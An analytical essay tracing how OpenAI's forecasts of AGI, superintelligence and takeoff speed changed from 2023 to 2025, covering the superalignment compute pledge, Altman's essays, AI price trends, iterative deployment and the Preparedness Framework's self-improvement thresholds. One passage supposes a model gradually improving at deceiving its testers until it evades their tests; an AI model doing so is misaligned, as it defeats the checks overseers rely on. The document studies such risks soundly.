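
### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI also pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. This meant a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023, however much it bought later. The Center for AI Safety omitted this limit in its newsletter, describing the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute".

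A person familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never learned whether the fixed amount meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last year. The table shows how much computing power the team would get under each reading, using an invented example in which OpenAI has 100 units in the first year and doubles its total annually.

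| Reading of the pledge | Share of OpenAI's computing power in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 2 units for three years, then 14 | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

Six people told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. On the last reading, most of that share was not yet due, so OpenAI may not have literally broken its promise. But executives also routinely turned down the team's requests for extra capacity, which is hard to reconcile with the company's description of the problem as one of the most important of our time. The team did publish research in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious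 ideas.

### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, ten months after the announcement. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. The company said it was integrating their work more deeply into its other research teams, a change that had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

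Leike left because of a long disagreement with OpenAI's leadership over the company's core priorities, Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that OpenAI should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models. He was "concerned we aren't on a trajectory to get there", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

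Sutskever made no such complaint. Fortune (2024) reported that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", and that he said he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally. He was much harsher two years later, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported his testimony that Altman's conduct had been "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. That is a serious criticism of how Altman ran the company, but it does not establish why Sutskever left.

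Altman and Brockman replied to Leike in a joint note, which appears in full in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. They wrote that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI, that OpenAI needed a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing, and that they were willing to delay releases for safety. They also promised research "targeting different timescales", so they did not give up on long-term work altogether. But they didn't mention superintelligence, the 2027 goal or the 20%. Kahn took the note to mean that OpenAI would focus more on testing the models it was developing than on theories about how to make later ones safe. If so, OpenAI had gone back to the February plan and dropped much of the precaution that Leike and Sutskever had added to it.

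Later that month OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee, led by Altman, to make recommendations on safety decisions. Fortune (2024) described it as having the same task as the old team, but recommendations do not replace research on an unsolved problem.

In a July 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five US senators asked whether OpenAI would keep its promise about computing power and, if not, what share it was devoting to safety. OpenAI answered that it would keep the promise. Altman added on X that the commitment was for "safety efforts across the entire company", NDTV reported. He is right that the original pledge was not for a single team, as OpenAI had written that it expected many teams to contribute. But the pledge was for aligning superintelligence, and the announcement had described making current products such as ChatGPT safer as separate, existing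 work. If that work now counted too, OpenAI could keep its promise much more easily.

### A date and a way to control speed

Unlike the February post, the texts from May to July 2023 gave a date for superintelligence. They gave none for AGI, so they set only a maximum length for the takeoff. If superintelligence arrived by the end of 2029, the time left until AGI and the whole takeoff from AGI to superintelligence would have to fit into six and a half years. In March, Altman had given five and ten years as examples of a slow takeoff. In this scenario, ten years would be impossible, and five would require AGI by the end of 2024.

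The yearly limit on capability was also new, and it was a more direct way to pursue the slow takeoff OpenAI preferred than the earlier suggestion about computing power. But the three men did not say how high the limit should be or when it should start. In their reply to Leike a year later, Altman and Brockman took credit for calling for international governance of AGI before it was popular, but did not mention the limit.

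## 2024 to January 2025: "we know how to build AGI"

In January 2024, Altman said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that AGI would come in the "reasonably close-ish future", but that it would "change the world much less than we all think" and would also change jobs less than expected. In another conversation there, he said people would "freak out for two weeks" and then get on with their lives. VentureBeat (2024) contrasted these remarks with *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in which he had warned that a misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause "grievous harm to the world".

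Altman also expected AGI to be a "surprisingly continuous thing", with a much better model every year, much as he had told Loizos in 2023. A continuous takeoff could still be fast. His new claim was that AGI itself would matter less, but he did not sound entirely convinced. Fortune (2024) reported that when the journalist Fareed Zakaria asked what people would still be best at, Altman admitted that "it does feel different this time", because general-purpose thinking is so close to what people value in themselves. Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the technology industry, accused him of shifting his story, though it granted that the new version had fewer contradictions.

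### AGI as a point along the way

Altman made the claim more fully on 4 December 2024, at the New York Times' DealBook Summit. Heath reports in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* that he guessed AGI would come sooner than most people think "and it will matter much less". Altman said that many of the safety problems that OpenAI and others had worried about would not come up when AGI arrived. He expected the world to go on in mostly the same way, with faster growth, followed by "a long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence". Windows Central quoted him as saying that OpenAI intended to treat AGI as a marker along the way and had left itself some flexibility.

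Altman said at the same event that superintelligence would be "more intense than people think", according to Spangler (2024) in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says Arrival of AI ‘Superintelligence’*. He still expected the upheaval that people associated with AGI, but at a later stage.

Altman gave two reasons why AGI would matter less. The first rests on his definition of AGI, which he sets well short of superintelligence. The second is that economic disruption would take longer than people think because there is "a lot of inertia in society". He said that perhaps not much would change in the first couple of years, and "then maybe a lot changes".

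Inertia would delay the effects of even very capable AI, including its effects on jobs, since companies have to reorganise before they can make much use of it. But inertia is not a good reason to expect a slow takeoff, because it does little to slow AI research. A developer can put a new model to work on its successor as soon as the model is ready, so a takeoff could be well under way inside a few companies while most offices look the same as before.

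In February 2023 Altman had called on developers to slow down together "at critical junctures", and the arrival of AGI was an obvious candidate. The December remarks implied that the slowdown could come later, since they placed the serious safety problems some time after AGI. Waiting is sensible if the continuation after AGI is long, because researchers would have years to study AGI before facing anything more dangerous. If it is short, developers who wait until after AGI will have used up most of the time they had to prepare.

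### "A few thousand days"

Altman had put a rough date on superintelligence in September 2024, in an essay on his personal blog called *The Intelligence Age*. He wrote that it was possible "in a few thousand days (!)", that it might take longer, and that he was confident it would come. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’ away*, worked out that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 days just under fourteen. Counted from the day of the essay, the range looks like this:

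| "A few thousand" | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 days | 5.5 | March 2030 |
| 3,000 days | 8.2 | December 2032 |
| 3,500 days | 9.6 | April 2034 |
| 5,000 days | 13.7 | June 2038 |

The prediction was no bolder than what OpenAI had published the year before, though TechSpot called it bold and pointed out that OpenAI was trying to raise at least $6 billion at the time. In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had thought something close to superintelligence conceivable within ten years, and in July Leike and Sutskever had written that it could arrive before the decade was out. Even the shortest reading of "a few thousand days" runs just past the end of 2029. The essay attracted far more attention than the earlier texts, perhaps because counting in days makes a date feel close.

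The essay briefly attributed progress to deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which had worked and got predictably better as developers added computing power and data. Altman warned that without far more computing power, AI could become scarce enough for people to fight over it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"*. In February 2023 he had counted on scarce computing power to keep the takeoff slow, but now he described the scarcity only as a danger.

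Altman was already predicting a delayed effect on work, writing that most jobs "will change more slowly than most people think". McKay, in *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age*, thought this underestimated how quickly office work was changing. McKay also reported that the business-school professor Ethan Mollick had called Altman's essay a victory lap but wondered whether it was premature.

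### Knowing what to do

In November 2024 Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, asked Altman about his estimate of a few thousand days. "That's our hope, our guess, whatever," Altman replied, according to a transcript on VoiceTube. He was extrapolating that if the progress of the previous three years continued for another three, six or nine, the resulting system would be able to do a great many things. He put nine years at about 3,500 days and acknowledged that OpenAI's progress might stall unexpectedly.

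He was more certain about how to reach AGI, saying he felt for the first time that "we actually know what to do". He added that getting there would still take "a huge amount of work", that there were some known unknowns, and that it would be hard and take a while.

He also complained that AGI had become a "badly overloaded" word. OpenAI had tried to get around this with a scale of five levels, which Fortune (2024) had described in July. Altman explained them to Tan:

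1. Chatbots.
2. Reasoners, which work through problems. Altman thought OpenAI had reached this level in 2024 with o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.
3. Agents, which carry out longer tasks and ask people for help when they need it.
4. Innovators, which can investigate something poorly understood over a long period, as a scientist does.
5. Systems that do this on the scale of a whole company.

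For some time Altman had expected the step from agents to innovators to be much harder than the previous one, and to need "medium-sized or larger new ideas". He told Tan that he had changed his mind, partly because of a hackathon where a start-up that makes engineering design software had connected o1 to its program. The model improved a wing section step by step, from one that would not fly to one with competitive lift. This is rather thin evidence about science in general, because a program can calculate the lift of every shape the model proposes, and scientists often have no comparable way to measure their progress. Still, Altman was revising a forecast about a particular ability, so the change was more than a redefinition of AGI.

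Heath wrote in December that Altman had recently teased the arrival of AGI as early as 2025. The most likely source is the end of this interview, when Tan asked Altman what he was excited about in 2025. Altman mentioned AGI in a single word, then said he was most excited about having a child. His answer is worth very little as a forecast compared with his statement, a few minutes earlier, that AGI would take a while.

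### "Reflections"

Altman published *Reflections* (2025) on his blog on 5 January. Most of it is about his dismissal by the board and the two years since ChatGPT's release, but near the end he wrote that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it".

The strength of this claim depends on the phrase "as we have traditionally understood it," which Altman did not explain. TIME interpreted it using the Charter's definition of AGI, which requires a system to work autonomously, while VentureBeat (2025) used the February 2023 definition, which does not. In an interview Bloomberg published the same day, Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said that each of the five levels is one that some people would call AGI, as PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reported. If chatbots, the first level, count as AGI, OpenAI had built it years earlier, but if only the fifth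 level counts, the company still had three levels to reach.

The word "traditionally" strengthens the claim by suggesting that Altman meant the old, demanding standard for AGI rather than the industry's more recent usage. But it also makes AGI sound like a goal from the company's past. This let Altman say that OpenAI was about to achieve what it was founded to do and, three sentences later, that it was moving on to something bigger.

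Knowing how to build AGI is also well short of having built it. The claim could mean that no new ideas are needed, only more computing power and hard work, or that OpenAI had a research plan it expected to succeed but still had problems to solve. Altman clearly meant the second in November, since he mentioned the unknowns. *Reflections* omits them and changes "I think we basically know" to "we are now confident".

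Altman had some reason to be more confident. On 20 December OpenAI had announced o3, the successor to o1, which he said marked the beginning of the "next phase" of AI (Goldman, 2024). PYMNTS reported that o3 had passed the threshold on ARC-AGI, a test made of abstract puzzles. The quick progress from o1 to o3 suggested that the method could still improve a lot, though doing well at puzzles is not general intelligence. *Reflections* gives no date for AGI, but TIME reported that Altman told Bloomberg it could come within the presidential term about to begin, which means by January 2029.

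The essay's one dated forecast was that AI agents might start to "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. A single useful agent at one company would be enough to fulfill the first part. The second part is a stronger claim, though Altman qualified both with "may". Agents are only the third of five levels on OpenAI's scale, so even if the whole forecast came true, the company would not have built AGI by the Charter's definition.

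Altman then wrote that OpenAI was starting to aim beyond AGI, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". The qualification suggests he expected people to use "superintelligence" loosely too, but he did not define it either. He said only that such tools could speed up scientific discovery far beyond what people can do alone. OpenAI had announced a team to protect people from superintelligence in July 2023, but Altman now presented superintelligence as the company's next goal and wrote that "we are here for the glorious future".

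Although the goal had changed, Altman wrote that OpenAI still considered gradual release the best way to make an AI system safe. The essay calls for "great care" but does not mention extinction, a yearly limit on capability or slowing down. The omissions may mean little, since it was a personal look back at two years, but readers might have expected a company that had just announced superintelligence as its aim to say how it would control such a system.

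### "A small number of years rather than a decade"

That same week, Altman said on *Re:Thinking*, a podcast hosted by the organisational psychologist Adam Grant, that a fast takeoff was more possible than he had thought and might take "a small number of years rather than a decade". Fortune (2025) dates the episode to 6 January.

This is the clearest change in his view of takeoff speed before *The Gentle Singularity*. In interviews in the first half of 2023 he had predicted a slow takeoff, and he now said himself that his view had changed. How much it had changed is less clear. "More possible" could describe a rise from 5% to 15% or from 30% to 60%, and he did not say that a fast takeoff had become the more likely outcome.

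Only a month before, Altman had spoken at DealBook of a "long continuation" between AGI and superintelligence. The two remarks need not conflict, because three or four years is a long time in an industry that replaces its best models every few months. He had also said at DealBook that little might change in "the first couple of years" and then a lot. A four-year takeoff with most of the upheaval in the second half would fit both descriptions. He may instead have changed his mind in December, when OpenAI announced o3, although podcasts are usually recorded some time before they appear.

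It would also fit some of his dates. If AGI arrived in January 2029, superintelligence would follow about one year later on the 2,000-day reading of *The Intelligence Age*, and about four years on the 3,000-day reading. On the 5,000-day reading, the gap would be more than nine years, close to the decade he now contrasted with a fast takeoff.

A shorter takeoff weakens the case for gradual release. At Davos, Altman had described one much better model each year. At that rate, developers in a three-year takeoff would get three chances, rather than the ten they would get in a ten-year takeoff, to release a system, see what goes wrong and correct it in the next. The last of the three models would also differ from its predecessor much more than in the slower takeoff, so lessons from earlier models would be less likely to apply to it. AI that does safety research could help developers learn faster,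 but OpenAI had disbanded the team it had set up to build such a system.

In 2023 Altman had said he was "very afraid" of fast takeoffs, yet OpenAI's policy did not change when his forecast changed in substance. *Reflections*, published the day before the podcast, contains no new plan and no hesitation about the old one.

### Expectations cut a hundredfold

By mid-January, rumours were circulating on X that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. In *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, Nolan (2025) traced them partly to hints from OpenAI employees and partly to a post by the writer known as Gwern Branwen.

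Branwen's theory was that reasoning models can produce training data for their successors. A model like o1 can spend a long time on a hard problem and try many approaches. Developers can keep the attempts that reach the right answer and train the next model on them, so that it finds quickly what the previous one found slowly. The next model then works at length on harder problems, and the cycle repeats. Branwen thought OpenAI might have "broken out" in this way. If so, rivals would no longer catch up in a few years, because o4 or o5 would be able to automate AI research and "finish off the rest".

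The first part of this is plausible, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Automating AI research is a much bigger step. Researchers also have to decide which questions are worth asking, and an experiment can take weeks and cost a lot, so there are far fewer checked answers to learn from.

On 20 January Altman wrote on X that "twitter hype is out of control again". He said that OpenAI was not going to deploy AGI the following month, "nor have we built it", and that people should cut their expectations "100x". This did not contradict *Reflections*, in which he had claimed to know how to build AGI but not to have built it. He did not address the speed of takeoff.

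Three days earlier, Noam Brown, a leading researcher at OpenAI, had written that there were good reasons for optimism but that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain", and that OpenAI had not achieved superintelligence. He thought o1 offered a new way to improve models by scaling them up, and that the company had only begun to use it. His mention of unsolved research problems makes it hard to read "we know how to build AGI" as a claim that only engineering was left.

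Some people outside the company had stronger doubts. TIME contrasted Altman's confidence with the scepticism of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that language models are too unreliable to lead to general intelligence. Nolan also mentioned reports that OpenAI and other developers had stalled in improving their models. Progress later resumed. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler recounts that Brockman told journalists "Welcome to the AGI era" when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after its largest training run so far.

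### Had the bar for AGI come down?

Heath's simpler explanation for Altman's confidence was that OpenAI now used "AGI" to mean something less advanced, and "superintelligence" for what its leaders used to call AGI. He had also heard that the company planned to combine its large language models and declare the result AGI.

Altman's texts support the first point. In February 2023 he wrote that AGI could increase abundance, "turbocharge" the economy and help discover new scientific knowledge. In January 2025 he credited superintelligence with almost the same benefits, including abundance and scientific discovery, and hardly mentioned what AGI would do. His dates also support it. If he had simply come to expect faster progress, he would probably have predicted superintelligence sooner too, but "a few thousand days" was no earlier than the dates OpenAI had given in 2023.

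Heath also saw a motive for lowering the bar. Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, some of Microsoft's rights would end once OpenAI's board decided that the company had reached AGI, so a lower bar could end those rights sooner. When the editor of The Economist asked about this at Davos, Altman said that the board would "need a time to sit down" and reconsider. But the motive is weaker than it looks, because if the agreement defined AGI by profits, as TIME reported, OpenAI could not end those rights just by calling a modest chatbot AGI. A lower bar would also bring forward the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI, which the company probably did not want. The term also stayed vague after the contract clause ended. At the Astra launch, Brockman said that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, and he still called it a "gray, fuzzy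 thing".

A lower bar for AGI explains most of the claim that AGI would matter less, and probably some of the confidence in *Reflections*. It does not explain all of that confidence, because Altman had also become more optimistic about agents and innovators, which OpenAI defines by what they can do.

A lower bar for AGI cannot explain Altman's podcast remark that the takeoff might be shorter than he had thought. Lowering the bar makes AGI arrive earlier but doesn't change when superintelligence arrives, so it makes the takeoff longer. Altman must therefore have come to believe that AI could improve faster once it reached a certain level, unless he was measuring the takeoff from some point after AGI, such as the first AI able to run its own research.

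## February to April 2025: gradual change in numbers, and a threshold for self-improvement

In January 2025 Altman raised the possibility of a takeoff lasting only a few years, but he did not explain what would drive it. *Three Observations* (Altman, 2025), which he posted on his blog on 9 February, was more specific. It describes three regularities in the economics of AI that together form a simple model of how AI progress changes the world.

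Altman used AGI to mean a system that can "tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields", though he acknowledged that the term was weakly defined. His definition is less demanding than the one in OpenAI's Charter. In a footnote aimed at journalists, he said he was not reinterpreting OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

### Intelligence, price and value

Altman's first claim is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, mainly computing power and data. He gave no unit, so suppose that one point of intelligence is whatever a tenfold increase in resources buys:

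*I* = log₁₀ *R*

Going from 1,000 units of resources to 10,000 adds one point, and so does going from 1 million to 10 million, which takes a thousand times as many extra units. Altman stressed that the gains are "continuous and predictable" however much a developer spends.

His second claim is that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. If *P*₀ is today's price and *t* is the number of years from now, then

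*P* = *P*₀ ÷ 10ᵗ

A piece of work that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 next year and $1 in three years.

The third claim is that the social and economic value of each step in intelligence grows "super-exponentially". If the growth were merely exponential, every extra point would multiply the value by the same factor. Here the factor itself rises. Altman gave no formula, but a simple one with this property, for a gain of *n* points, is

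*V* = *V*₀ × 2 × 4 × 8 × … × 2ⁿ

The first point doubles the value of AI, the second quadruples it and the third multiplies it by eight.

To combine the three, suppose a developer spends the same budget *B* every year. After *t* years, that budget buys resources that would cost *B* × 10ᵗ at today's prices, so the developer's best model has an intelligence of log₁₀ *B* + *t*. Intelligence therefore rises by one point a year without any increase in spending. Tripling the budget every year raises the gain to about one and a half points a year, and multiplying it by ten every year raises the gain to two. The table shows the fixed-budget case in an invented world where AI starts out producing $0.1 trillion a year and everything else produces a steady $100 trillion.

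| Year | Resources the budget buys | Points gained | Value of AI (trillions) | AI's share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | $0.1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | $0.2 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 100 | 2 | $0.8 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3 | $6.4 | 6% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 4 | $102 | 51% |

In this scenario, intelligence rises by the same amount each year, with no visible takeoff. AI barely affects the economy for two years, but makes up half of it two years later. Altman's forecast in the essay is similar. He wrote that the world "will not change all at once" and that people would spend 2025 much as they had spent 2024, but that the long-term changes would be huge.

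In this example, world output doubles between year 0 and year 4, before it first doubles within a single year, so the takeoff barely passes Christiano's test for a slow one. In year 5, however, the formula would multiply world output by nearly 17. No real economy could grow that fast, so Altman's third claim can hold only until factories, energy supplies or people's habits limit growth.

The link between the model's first two claims is also weak. Prices are falling for customers who want work that existing models can already do, but that doesn't mean the resources for a better model get cheaper at the same rate. If they get only about three times cheaper each year, a fixed budget buys half a point a year, and the four years in the table become eight.

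Intelligence also has no natural scale, so someone could score the same models in a way that makes intelligence rise in direct proportion to resources. The first claim would then be false and the third would need restating, even though the models had not changed. The link between resources and value is the same on any scale, and Altman needs it for his conclusion that he saw no reason for "exponentially increasing investment to stop". If each tenfold increase in resources only doubled the value of AI, investors would presumably lose interest. Altman offered evidence for his claim about prices and mentioned scaling laws (measured relationships between the resources put into models and their performance) in support of the first claim. He offered no evidence for the claim about value, on which the argument for investment depends.

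He also left out recursive self-improvement. He imagined an AI agent that could do most of what a software engineer with a few years' experience can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of supervision and would not have big new ideas. He then asked readers to imagine 1,000 of these agents, or 1 million. If prices fall tenfold a year, the rate he gave, the money that pays for one agent will pay for 1,000 after three years and 1 million after six. Some of them could presumably work on AI, and prices might then fall even faster. The essay describes a steady rate of progress, so it cannot explain why Altman had come to think a fast takeoff more likely.

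### Checking the price claim

As evidence on prices, Altman cited a drop of about 150-fold in the price per token (a fragment of text, often a short word) between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Over those 15 to 18 months, the price fell at a rate of 28- to 55-fold a year, several times faster than the rule he was illustrating.

Later measurements support the rule better than the example does, and Altman's round number is a fair summary of them. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The annual fall was 16- to 19-fold for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for puzzles based on games. An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach,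 Lynch and colleagues, 2025), estimates a fall of five- to tenfold a year.

Roodman and Bye's findings can also explain Altman's odd example, because he picked a model whose price was in its steepest decline. They found that prices fall 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a level of performance, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the decline slows evenly in between, the price drops about 140-fold in the first 18 months, which is close to Altman's figure.

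The slowdown matters for his most striking forecast, that anyone in 2035 should be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everyone alive in 2025. He did not show how he arrived at this, but a tenfold fall in price every year for ten years is a factor of 10 billion, slightly more than the world's population. Small differences in the yearly rate become enormous over a decade:

| Yearly fall in price | How much more the same money buys after ten years |
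|---|---|
| 5-fold | 10 million times |
| 10-fold | 10 billion times |
| 13-fold | 138 billion times |

If the price of one person's worth of thinking instead follows the pattern Roodman and Bye found, falling steeply for two years and then 4.7-fold a year for eight, it would fall by a factor of a little over 80 million in total. Each person would then command as much thinking as the whole population of Germany does, rather than that of the world. That would still transform any economy, but the factor is less than a hundredth of the one Altman forecast.

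Prices are also an imperfect measure of technical progress. Nils H. Lehr, a reader commenting under the article, pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so customers pay less than the service costs. Another reader thought the cost of finished work would fall much more slowly than the cost of benchmark answers, because people still have to check the work and repeat failed attempts. The fall in prices also applies only to a fixed level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the progress on difficult benchmarks came from using more expensive models, so the best AI available can become more expensive even as last year's level of performance gets cheaper.

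Altman's essay also shifted OpenAI's policy for the approach to AGI from restraint towards giving people more freedom with the technology. In February 2023 OpenAI had written that it was becoming "increasingly cautious" with its models as they got closer to AGI, and that it would be more cautious than many users would like. Altman still expected some unpopular decisions about safety, and said he never wanted to be reckless. But he now thought OpenAI should move towards "individual empowerment" as it approached AGI, which included making more of its technology open source, because he saw authoritarian governments using AI to watch and control their citizens as the likely alternative.

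### AGI as a point on a line

In early March 2025, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to see AGI as "a discontinuous moment" when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness".

OpenAI drew opposite lessons about safety from the two views. If AGI arrives in a single jump, developers can learn little about it from today's systems and can only rehearse by treating weak systems as though they were dangerous. If progress is continuous, each system resembles the next, so the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the one people are already using. OpenAI based its case for iterative deployment on this second view, under which it said releasing models "aids rather than opposes safety".

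The post did not say how long the takeoff would last. OpenAI expected AGI's transformative impact to start "within a few years", and thought the world after AGI would probably differ from today's more than today's differs from the world of the 1500s. Even smooth change on that scale would be hard to keep up with if it took only ten years.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubted that the steps between OpenAI's models would always be small enough for iterative deployment to work. He said in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) that the method is best suited to very frequent releases with minor changes.

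Zvi Mowshowitz raised a different objection in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He agreed that AI would not switch instantly from useless to self-improving, and he supported iterative deployment for the time being. But he expected "phase changes" in which existing precautions stop working. For example, a model's ability to deceive its testers might improve gradually until a new version evades tests that caught the previous one. He concluded that iterative deployment is good only if a developer also uses it to work out when to stop.

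OpenAI allowed for some of this, writing that lessons from earlier models and training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that a model's risks might one day be unacceptable. In that case, OpenAI might test the model in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release only tools that the AI had developed and keep the AI itself private. These options are more concrete than its 2023 promise to change its deployment plans. Its stated aim was still to reduce the risks so that people could have the benefits, and it did not list stopping development as an option.

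OpenAI said in the same post that it assesses models both before and after release, so some other critics went too far. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public", and Gary Marcus called it an excuse to release products without first testing them in isolation. Critics can still reasonably ask whether OpenAI's tests are good enough.

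### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI gave GPT-2 as an example of its older thinking. It announced the language model, which could write a few coherent paragraphs, in February 2019, but at first withheld the full version for fear of misuse. OpenAI now described that decision as the kind of outsized caution that follows from expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had taken part in the discussions about GPT-2's release. He praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting history. He said that none of the caution over GPT-2 had been based on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. He said the release had been gradual, OpenAI had shared lessons at each step, and many security experts had thanked it. He called the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and an early example of it.

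OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, from August 2019, supports Brundage's account. The company released a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. It planned to release the full model, with 1,558 million, a few months later, unless misuse or new research gave it reason not to. Each version was two to three times the size of the one before. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the full model, and OpenAI talked to more than five groups that had built their own copies.

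OpenAI also learned from deploying GPT-2. In one experiment at Cornell, 72% of readers judged articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. Programs for detecting machine-written text were right about 90% to 95% of the time, but OpenAI thought they would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. These results gave the company a reason to slow down, and made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

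MIT Technology Review reported at the time that OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use. Some researchers thought the copies had made its secrecy pointless, while others considered the staged release a useful experiment. Mowshowitz has a persuasive answer to those who thought the caution excessive. Critics had demanded that OpenAI publish the whole model immediately, when nobody knew what people would do with it and nobody could have taken it back. The danger turned out to be negligible, but OpenAI found that out by releasing the model in stages.

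Brundage also thought the post was setting up a burden of proof under which worries are alarmist and only "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" can justify acting on them. He considered that "a very dangerous mentality" with more powerful systems. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, though it might answer that it had promised in the same post to act "before risks fully materialize".

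OpenAI appears to have edited the passage. The version Mowshowitz quoted refers to "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power", while OpenAI's page now has "outsized caution" and adds that safety lessons come from it. The page also says OpenAI "initially" didn't release GPT-2, a word missing from his quotation. Whether or not Brundage prompted these changes, they make the early caution sound less foolish. OpenAI still attributes that caution to a belief in sudden AGI.

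### Was the continuous view new?

The technology press treated the post as news. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* described the change as a significant revision of how the company thought AGI would emerge. But OpenAI did not say when it had held the old view, and Altman's remarks to Loizos in January 2023 suggest that he had dropped it by then, if he ever held it.

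The safety policy had also appeared in earlier OpenAI documents. *Language model safety and misuse*, which reviewed two years of outside access to the company's models beginning in June 2020, reported that deployment had taught OpenAI far more about safety than research alone could have. In February 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond* made gradual release central to OpenAI's strategy.

That 2023 post contained only part of the continuous view, however. OpenAI preferred a gradual takeoff but treated its speed as an open question and tried to influence it. In March 2025 it stated as fact that progress is continuous and based its safety policy on that, though it added that it was "open to being wrong" about how progress would unfold. Its confidence changed more than its forecast did, but a company confident in gradual progress has less reason to plan for a sudden takeoff.

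OpenAI's older Charter fits the view that the company said it had abandoned. The Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI makes sense only if AGI is a recognisable event that a project can be two years away from. If the first AGI is one unremarkable point in a series, no one can say when that promise takes effect.

### Defining a fast takeoff

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI published the second version of its policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It addresses AI that speeds up AI research, which neither the February essay nor the March post discusses. The framework covers abilities that could cause "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI committed to tracking three of them: help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. The first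 version had included self-improvement in a broader category called Model Autonomy. OpenAI separated it because it saw a distinct danger of "a hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities".

It set two thresholds:

| Threshold | What the model does | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | Has an impact equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to their 2024 baseline | Protect the model with security controls that meet its High standard |
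| **Critical** | Can fully automate AI research and development. Either of two signs is enough: "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or a generational improvement in models in one-fifth of the calendar time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months" | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, "sped up to just 4 weeks". The normal time must therefore have been 20 weeks. At the Critical pace, a company moves through generations like this:

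| Time at the Critical pace | Generations | Time the same progress took at the 2024 pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1 | 20 weeks |
| 13 weeks | 3¼ | 15 months |
| 26 weeks | 6½ | 2½ years |
| 52 weeks | 13 | 5 years |

This threshold makes the idea of a fast takeoff measurable. Ten years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace would take two years. OpenAI could in principle observe a fivefold acceleration internally before it showed up in the economic statistics that Christiano's test relies on. The figure is a minimum, because a real loop of self-improvement could go faster.

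In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed a limit on the growth of AI capability without saying how high it should be. The new policy sets a numerical threshold and specifies a consequence for reaching it, although it binds only OpenAI. It also applies to models that the company has no plans to release.

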